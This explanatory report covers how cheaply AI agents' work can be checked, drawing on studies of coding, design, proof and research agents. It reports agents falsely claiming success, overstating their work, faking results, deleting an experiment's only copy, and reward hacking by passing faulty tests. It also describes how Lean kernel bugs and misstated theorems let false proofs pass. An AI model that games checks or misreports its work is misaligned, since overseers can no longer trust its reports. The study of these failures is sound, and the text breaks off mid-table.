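Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, measured how many errors the cheapest check catches in mechanical design. Four models wrote code for 13 parts, such as flanges and brackets, and a geometry program compared each finished part with its specification. Of 468 attempts, 151 failed. In 95 of these the code produced no valid solid at all, which is hard to overlook. The other 56 produced a valid solid with the wrong shape, such as a plate whose holes stopped partway through. The agents declared 31 of those parts finished. (Thirteen of the 31 were versions of one bracket whose specification has two reasonable readings, so some of the blame lies with the request.)

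Moving one step up the table greatly reduced silent errors. When agents submitted parts without measuring them, 22 of the 120 valid parts they declared finished were wrong, a silent-error share of 18.3%. Rodrigues and colleagues then required agents to see measurements of the final version before declaring it finished, and let them revise it. The share fell to 5 in 126, or 4.0%, but the agents read about 13 times as much text per part and wrote about twice as much. One of the five remaining errors was a bushing whose hole stopped halfway. The agent noted this in its last message but still declared the part done, much as Dip and colleagues' agents reported numbers they had just seen flagged.

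### How often agents fail silently

Most workflows have no geometry program to measure the result, and the agent's final message is often the only signal of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A database showed whether each agent had changed the booking or issued the refund. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs. If a company accepted every run that ended with such a claim, about 12% of the accepted runs would be failures, assuming that all successful runs also ended with one.

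In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the agents claimed success in only 3% of failed runs, which would make the share about 0.4%. Advani cautions that this is a single domain with 15 such cases, so something else about it could explain the difference.

Agents are worse at reporting failure when someone has made the task misleading. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites that researchers had tampered with. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and finished without checking the order status.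 These rates come from deliberately altered sites and are weak evidence about ordinary browsing.

The best evidence on ordinary work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared 435 agent reports from a random sample of real sessions between developers and coding agents with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the 37% does not measure how often the software was broken. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent said its fix ensured that certain database tables would exist, but the routine it had added discarded every command it was given. The user found out when the same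 errors came back.

Another AI model can sometimes catch false claims, but results vary widely. Advani asked five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate false claims of success from true ones. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues gave the newer GPT-6 Astra a guide to common types of false claim and had it compare each claim with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. An AI checker, like a program, therefore works better when it has a specific condition to test.

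Feedback during the work also matters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 long runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Agents repairing software overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Agents operating a computer usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, since they got little feedback on whether a fix had worked. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. In 84% of the failed runs in these two areas, the last step looked correct by itself. Agents faked results most often in open-ended, science-style tasks, where no automatic check could expose them.

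Rahman and colleagues also found damage in runs that passed. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the run still counted as solved. A check on the final output can't expose harm done along the way unless someone has specified what the agent must leave alone. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-focused tasks.

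Agents can also turn a loud error into a silent one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs around the clock. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The language model read the page, wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and sent it to the user. Gray's rule depends on the recipient treating a failure signal as a failure, but a language model may use it as source material. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them, while the system's 4,286 unit tests mostly kept passing. Wu included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed at first, so the figures describe how silent errors are found, not how good the tests were overall.

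### The silent-error share

How many errors get through depends on how often the agent is wrong and how many of its errors the checker catches. Let p be the chance that an output is right, and d the checker's detection rate. If we ignore false alarms, the checker accepts all the right outputs, which are a share p of the total. The wrong outputs are a share 1 − p, and the checker misses a fraction 1 − d of them, so it also accepts (1 − p)(1 − d). The silent-error share is the wrong part of everything accepted:

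(1 − p)(1 − d) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

The table works through three cases for 1,000 outputs each.

| p | d | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong and caught | Silent-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 900 | 5 | 95 | 0.55% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 900 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 100 | 45 | 855 | 31% |

The formula fits the mechanical parts well. Without measurement, 64% of the attempts were right. Requiring a valid solid and a claim of completion stopped 34 of the 56 wrong ones, so d was 0.61. The formula gives 18.0% as the share of accepted attempts that were wrong, and the true figure was 18.3%. They differ because the requirement also stopped two correct parts that the agents never declared finished.

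The first and third cases use the same checker, but the share is 56 times higher in the third. A checker divides the odds of an error by a fixed amount, here 20, so the result depends heavily on the starting odds. The odds fall from 1:9 to 1:180 for the good agent and from 9:1 to 9:20 for the poor one, which is still nearly one wrong output for every two right ones. To bring the poor agent's share down to 0.55%, the checker would have to catch 99.94% of its errors.

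An agent that retries a hard task until a check passes is in the same position as the poor agent. If it tries each task once, it gets 10% right, submits an unnoticed wrong answer on 4.5%, and visibly fails on the other 85.5%. If it retries until something passes, it needs about seven attempts per task on average, and every task ends with a pass. It then has right answers on 69% of the tasks and unnoticed wrong answers on 31%.

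This assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent instead succeeds 20% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, its average chance of success is still 10%. But every output that passes on the impossible tasks is wrong, and with unlimited retries 58% of all accepted answers are wrong.

Dip and colleagues tested a version of their system that accepted any count that passed the check but left the rejected count visible. Some agents kept sending different queries until one passed, whether or not it answered the question. With this version, the open models got 8.8% of answers wrong on average, and the worst model got 24.8% wrong. Repeated queries accounted for about half of the wrong answers. A workflow can limit the problem by capping the number of attempts or by sending any output that needed many attempts to a stronger check.

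### When is an agent safe and worthwhile to deploy?

An agent has to meet two conditions. Its silent-error share must be tolerable for the stakes, and the checking needed to reach that share must cost less than the agent saves. Let t be the highest tolerable share. If an unnoticed error costs 99 times as much as a right output saves, for example, the agent breaks even when 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, so t has to be below 1%. With M, R and H as before (the time the model takes, the time to check and the time to do the task by hand), the conditions are:

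1. (1 − p)(1 − d) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)] ≤ t
2. M + R + (1 − p)dH < H

R is the time taken by a check thorough enough to reach the detection rate d. The first condition sets the lowest acceptable detection rate, d = 1 − [t/(1 − t)] × [p/(1 − p)]. Substituting this rate into the second condition gives the highest checking ratio at which the agent still saves time. The table uses t = 1% and leaves out the model's own time.

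| p | Detection rate needed | Highest R/H that saves time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.51 |
| 70% | 97.6% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 0.91 |

A less reliable agent needs a more thorough check and leaves less time for it. This hardly matters when checking is quick. If a test suite catches 99.9% of errors in a hundredth of the time the task takes, even an agent that is right one time in ten can be worth using.

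When checking is slow, the employer can save time or have a low error rate, but not both. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write by hand and the agent gets it right 70% of the time. A check that catches 97.6% of the errors takes eight hours. Redoing the rejected reports brings the average total to 10.9 hours, longer than writing the report by hand. A seven-hour check that catches 95% of the errors saves nine minutes per report, but 2.1% of the accepted reports are wrong, which is twice the limit for silent errors. A three-hour check that catches half of the errors cuts the total to 4.5 hours, but nearly 18% of the accepted reports are wrong.

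The values of p and d are also hardest to measure for tasks that take a lot of work to check. To estimate either, someone has to establish which outputs in a sample are wrong. This takes minutes for code with a good reference solution, but for a research report it takes the hours of expert time that the employer hoped to save.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a framework for delegating tasks to AI agents or people. It lists verifiability among eleven characteristics that a delegator should assess when deciding what to delegate. The delegator can delegate proofs and formally verified code to an agent it has no reason to trust, but open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight.

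Tomašev and colleagues' central rule is "contract-first decomposition", which means that nobody should delegate a task until there is a precise way to verify the result. If an output is too subjective or complex to verify, or verifying it would take too many resources, the delegator splits the task into smaller pieces until each one suits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. They also count negotiating, contracting and verifying as overhead. This overhead can exceed the value of a short, low-stakes task, so they would let such tasks skip the whole procedure.

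Reversibility, another of the eleven characteristics, affects how much error is tolerable. If an agent fails to draft an email, the system can reassign the task. If it fails at a critical task that nobody can undo, such as a large financial trade, the system should stop at once or call in a person. Likewise, t can be higher for work that someone can still correct after accepting it.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that some errors will surface long after a task is marked complete. They propose that the agent put down a deposit, which it can lose if the client challenges the work within a set period. Errors found later lower the agent's reputation. These measures give agents a reason to be careful and may compensate the client, but they don't expose errors sooner.

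Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiments with it. The rule about splitting tasks is the most doubtful part, because deciding how to split a task is a judgement that can be wrong without breaking any condition. If an agent divides a study of a new market into twenty facts to look up, and none of them concerns how competitors will respond, all twenty checks can pass and the study can still be wrong.

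## How much do passing tests and machine-checked proofs establish?

Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until each piece can be checked with a unit test or a formal proof. Running either check takes computer time but very little human time, so software and mathematics are the best domains for letting an agent work alone. But a test suite covers only the cases someone wrote down, and a proof checker confirms only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Experts still have to spend time finding out whether those cases or that statement match what people wanted.

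### A loop around a test suite

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. An agent with hundreds of these tests can repeatedly change the code, run the tests and read the failures, without anyone having to inspect the versions in between. If a change breaks tested behaviour, a test fails and the agent repairs or abandons the change, so these mistakes don't accumulate over a long run.

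The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described such a run in February 2026. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the language C, in 100,000 lines of code, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The work went as follows:

1. A script starts an agent in a fresh copy of the project, with notes from earlier sessions.
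2. The agent picks a problem, such as a failing test, and writes a small file to claim it so that no other agent takes it.
3. It changes the code and runs the tests until it is satisfied.
4. It merges its work with the other agents' changes and removes the claim, and the script starts a new session.

Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents with a faulty verifier would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change. Agents left alone would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only a 1% or 10% sample. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples varied across agents so that together they still covered all the tests.

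The loop stalled on Linux. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures to share out, but building the Linux kernel is one huge task, and all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini's solution was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random subset with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in that subset, and the agents could narrow it down further. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the suspects each time would find it in about ten builds. (Some pairs of files failed only together, which took extra work.)

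Carlini's figures are consistent, though some need qualifying. The bill was just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line. The agents generated about 1,400 tokens, or word fragments, for every line in the finished compiler, so most of their output was reasoning, commands and discarded attempts. The bill excludes Carlini's time, as well as GCC and the existing test suites, which other programmers had already built. Much of the work of checking had therefore been done before the project began. The compiler builds Linux for three types of processor, but for one of them, x86, it relies on GCC for part of the start-up code, because its own version took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

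The compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including one designed to be especially hard on compilers. This is good evidence that the programs it compiles give the right results, but not that they run fast. They run less efficiently than programs compiled by GCC with all optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never verified themselves.

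### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Most software is maintained by people who will have to read and change the code later, and they want more from a patch (a proposed change to the code) than that it passes tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the maintainers' standard with passing tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to grade patches for 500 real problems from open-source projects.

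METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 problems.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI merge rates by this baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average about 24 percentage points below test scores, compared with 35 points before it.

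These figures give a rough silent-error share for a test suite. The tests accepted about 56% of the AI patches, and subtracting 24 points leaves about 32% that maintainers would merge. If a mergeable patch is the standard, the tests caught about 65% of the unacceptable patches, and about 43% of the patches that passed were unacceptable (METR puts this share at roughly half). The tests were still useful as a filter. Out of 100 patches, they rejected 44 without using any maintainer time, leaving 56 to review for 32 merges. That is 1.75 reviews per merged patch, compared with 3.1 if maintainers reviewed all 100.

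Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch was badly written or ignored the project's standards, it broke other code, or it didn't solve the problem. Only the last two are errors in the usual sense. Someone who wants a script to run once has little reason to care about the first, so for that person the silent-error share is lower than 43%. Newer Claude models had more patches whose only fault was poor code quality. But objections to style don't explain the whole gap. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the AI scores were still roughly half the test scores.

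METR attaches several caveats. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after review, so the results don't show that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and might have recognised the old human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

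The study's evidence on whether the gap is growing is weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. All five models are now obsolete, and newer ones may well write code that maintainers like better.

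METR also asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. Those answers would give a checking ratio for real code review, but METR's write-up doesn't include them.

### When the tests are wrong

Test suites also need to be checked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended after finding serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

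An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed the same tasks. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

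The faults were of four main types:

| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details the request never mentioned | Correct code fails |
| The request leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce | Reasonable code fails |
| The request points to the wrong behaviour | Code that follows the request fails |
| Tests cover too little of the requested feature | Incomplete code passes |

Only the last type produces silent errors. The engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher named it in only 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews. It is also the hardest fault to notice, because nobody complains about a missing test as they would about a test that rejects good code.

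If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task and no broken ones scores 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain some of those passes. In the others, the model probably guessed a detail that the task didn't specify, or had seen the solution in its training data, a problem OpenAI had found in the older benchmark. Passing in any of these ways doesn't demonstrate the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

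The audit also shows roughly how much work a reliable checker takes. Reviewing 286 tasks five times each takes 1,430 expert reviews, and that covers only the tasks an automatic filter had already picked out. OpenAI says that AI agents now make such audits much more practical, but the engineers' verdicts were stricter, which suggests that agents don't yet replace them.

### Passing without doing the task

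A faulty test is more dangerous when an agent notices the fault and exploits it, which is known as reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see when they do this. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, but that was the only way to pass, so every pass on that test was a silent error.

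GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among single agents, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Most automatic pipelines work this way, and agents in a real pipeline could easily infer the rule.

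Cheating then spread through the record of past submissions that teammates could read. When the record showed a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this did not stop the spread, because rejected cheats stayed in the record where other agents could copy them. After seeing a cheat there, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 of 172 agents still cheated.

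Other measures worked better, though not in every case. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. It seems sensible to hide rejected work from other agents and give agents an easy way to report a bad test, although Vaid didn't test either as a complete design.

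Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This shows that a model can respond to a bad test by telling its users. But the ranking of models may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The first cheat was also planted in most cases, and the experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, so they don't show how often such cheating happens in deployed systems.

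A stricter checker doesn't remove the problem if the grader built around it has gaps. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that satisfied a grader based on the proof assistant Lean without proving the theorems they were given.

### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a user writes a statement and its proof as code. Lean turns the proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

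Suppose the kernel has already accepted that the square of every even number is even, and that 6 is even. It will then accept that the square of 6 is even, because one of its rules allows a general statement to be applied to a particular case. It will not accept that the square of 7 is even, because nothing establishes that 7 is even. The check doesn't depend on what the proof is for, who wrote it or why anyone thought of that step.

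A small program, the kernel, can check a proof that nobody has read because each step is trivial to check by itself, even if finding the steps took great ingenuity. A longer proof just takes longer to check. A human reader is more likely to miss an error as a proof gets longer, but the kernel examines every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Everything else, including the AI model that wrote the proof, can be unreliable without letting a false theorem through. Unlike a test suite, an accepted proof covers every case that the statement covers.

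AI has greatly reduced the time needed to produce machine-checked proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took AI 11 days and came to 13 million lines. The line counts aren't really comparable, because AI-written proofs are often bloated. Another AI-written proof, for example, shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

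The largest example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. That is nearly seven times the size of Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics that Lean users have built since 2017. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the proof and no comments.

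A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
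4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the checks, told NPR that nobody understands the proof but that no other proof had inspired as much confidence (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). That confidence is reasonable because people had to judge only the statement and the machinery that checked the proof. A conventional proof of this length would depend on referees staying alert through tens of thousands of pages.

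### What people still have to read

Only the first of the four grounds depends on someone understanding the mathematics. The kernel guarantees that the formal statement is true, given its axioms, but it doesn't check whether the statement means the same thing as the headline.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of how easily a theorem can be misstated. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes 0. The resulting statement is false, because a, b and c can all be 0. Lean accepts the statement as well formed and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

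If a mistake made the formal statement false, it would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement true but too weak is worse, because the proof goes through. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny files that all compile cleanly, most of which appear to prove absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 5. Automatic checks can catch some tricks, such as an added axiom or a placeholder where the proof should be. But three files change what a definition or a type means and pass every automatic check, including a second kernel, so only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will catch them.

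The mismatch can also occur without any deception. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. A reader who assumed that the Lean code verified the paper's main result would have been wrong.

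The invariant subspace problem shows what a careful reading involves. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space linearly, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves its points outside it. For example, a rotation of three-dimensional space leaves its axis where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, a space with lengths and angles) must have a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample found by a Claude model, so the answer is no.

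*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the 3,753-line Lean proof from its source files, ran it through three kernels and confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The auditors then expanded every definition in the theorem's statement to see what it means.

The audit confirmed, among other details, that the theorem concerns a Hilbert space. Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed counterexamples in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may not be defined. If the formal statement had asked only for a Banach space, Claude's theorem would have been true and correctly proved, but the result would already have been known for about 40 years.

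The other was the word "closed". A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Without that word, the claimed counterexample would be impossible, because every operator T would have an invariant subspace. To construct one, take any nonzero point x, apply T repeatedly to get x, Tx, T²x and so on, and collect all finite linear combinations of these points. T maps this collection into itself, and the collection is too small to be the whole space. Go Check Yourself deleted the closedness condition and found that Lean no longer accepted the proof, then proved that the altered statement is false. Tests like these show that the proof depends on the condition that makes the problem hard.

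How much someone has to read depends mainly on how many of the definitions a trusted library already contains.

| Statement | New definitions a reader must trust | Who has checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None beyond Mathlib | Lean and number theory experts, before the proof existed |
| Invariant subspace problem | None, once restated in Mathlib's own terms | Go Check Yourself |
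| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines | Nobody known to Xena by mid-November 2026 |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines | Awaiting review in November 2026 |

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it. Checking 5,600 lines at a minute a line would take more than two working weeks, and some of the definitions describe very complicated objects. Xena points out that the best current evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is better evidence than it sounds, because if the code defined one of the groups on the list incorrectly, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But the proof would not reveal a list that was too broad or a definition of "simple group" that was too narrow,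 since either error would make the theorem easier to prove.

Some mathematicians want AI to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the goal but think, in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, that doing it badly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. A library with unvetted definitions would certainly undo much of the advantage described here, because every theorem that used it would need the kind of reading that Mathlib makes unnecessary.

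### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was false, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel, which the Lean developers fixed an hour after receiving a report of it. Nanoda did make that check, but it accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug that was already fixed in its latest version.

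Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post by the logician Lawrence Paulson, draws a discouraging lesson. Paulson doesn't know of a single case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that breaks down too. The criticism is fair as history. But the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, one of them out of date, and each further checker makes such a coincidence less likely as long as its authors haven't copied the same code. (Another checker, lean4lean, had copied the faulty part and had the same bug.)

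The Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that models have become very good at finding kernel bugs, and that some people worry an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit one instead. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without someone asking it to. The Lean developers nevertheless decided they needed a checker that was itself proved correct.

### Verified software and its specification

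That checker, con-leche, is a good example of verified software, a program with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The specification is that any body of mathematics con-leche accepts has a model in set theory and therefore can't contain a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker's logic.

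The verified program is also fast. Con-leche uses 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Users still have to trust the compiler, because a bug in it could make con-leche's results wrong. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to share the same bug.

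However, Con-leche had an unusual advantage because its specification fits in a sentence and it builds on a mathematical model of Lean that the logician Mario Carneiro had already worked out. Even so, Breitner spent several weeks with Claude on an earlier design before abandoning it because it was too slow. Claude did the proving, but deciding what to prove and how to set it up took a specialist's judgement.

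Ordinary software rarely starts with a formal specification. A formal version of "the payroll program pays everyone correctly" has to include tax rules, overtime agreements, sick leave and corrections to last month's hours. Someone who knows payroll then has to confirm that the formal version is right, much as a mathematician has to read the definitions behind a theorem. Lahiri's example of a specification that an empty list would satisfy shows that experts can miss an omission even in a problem a few lines long.

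Few studies have directly measured how long people take to write and check specifications for everyday programs. The closest figures come from mathematics, and they probably understate the work for software. Stating the classification of finite simple groups took about 5,600 lines of definitions, even though mathematicians agree on what a finite simple group is. A business process can be just as complicated, with less agreement about what it should do. As AI speeds up proofs, the time needed to write and check specifications limits how much total time it can save, just as review time does for office tasks. If the specification takes half of the total time, an AI that produces the proof instantly only halves the total.

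### What stays expensive

For code, running the tests takes little effort, and most of the work is in deciding what to test and judging everything the tests leave out. The compiler project had decades of existing test material for its language and a trusted compiler to compare against. A company that asks agents to build a new product has neither, so its staff have to decide the right behaviour in each case before a test can check for it. They also have to judge whether the code is secure and whether anyone will be able to maintain it. METR's maintainers were judging maintainability when they rejected patches that worked.

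Checking the steps of a proof now takes almost no effort, but confirming the definitions and understanding the argument take much more. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objects that no person can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The objection about certainty is weak, since nobody is fully certain of a long human proof either, and this one has been checked far more than most. The objection about understanding is much stronger. Mathematicians can already use the Riemann hypothesis as a fact, but to adapt the method to another problem they have to work out what it is, and Alpöge can't yet explain all of it.

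The difficulty of that work varies greatly. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports Alpöge's estimate that a written version of the Riemann proof would run to about 60,000 pages. The invariant subspace proof is short enough that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a readable explanation within days. Both theorems are proved, but so far only the invariant subspace proof is much use to someone who needs to know why the theorem is true.

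## Why can checking a research report cost almost as much as writing it?

No program can check a research report the way Lean's kernel checks a proof, because a report makes claims in ordinary language, relies on other people's documents and draws a conclusion that may not appear in any of them. Several companies now sell deep-research agents, which search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations. The citations help readers check the report, but only for some of the errors it can contain.

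### Five checks

Someone who wants to rely on such a report has five things to find out:

1. Does each cited source exist?
2. Does the source support the claim?
3. Is the source reliable?
4. Is there contrary evidence that the report leaves out?
5. Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?

Checking whether a source exists takes a minute or less, and a program can do most of it. Checking whether it supports the claim requires finding the right passage and comparing the details. In one example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of agents on investment research, an agent wrote that Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the regulator's own page on the case. The link worked and the page was about the right investigation, but a reader would have to check its timetable to see that it gives the closing date as 3 November.

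Paraphrasing makes it harder to find the source passage behind a claim. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators had to check single sentences from agents' reports against a plan, several pages of research notes and a list of web addresses. Their instructions recommend searching for paraphrases of the key terms, because the exact words may not appear.

A true claim can also have a worthless citation. Another report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* correctly put the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys at $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, therefore has its AI checker judge separately whether the original citation supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

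A report can quote a bad survey accurately, so the checker also has to judge whether the source is reliable. This takes longer when the source is a study whose methods the checker has to read.

Omissions take the most work to check, because the checker has to repeat the search until it turns up nothing new, which is also when a careful author would have stopped. Judging the conclusion takes one close reading, if the checker already knows the evidence.

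### Eight hours for 60 claims

Suppose a report makes 60 important claims, and each takes eight minutes to check against its source. Suppose also that a person would have needed 16 hours to produce the report by hand, ten for searching and reading and six for analysis and writing. These figures are illustrative.

| What the checker does | Assumption | Time |
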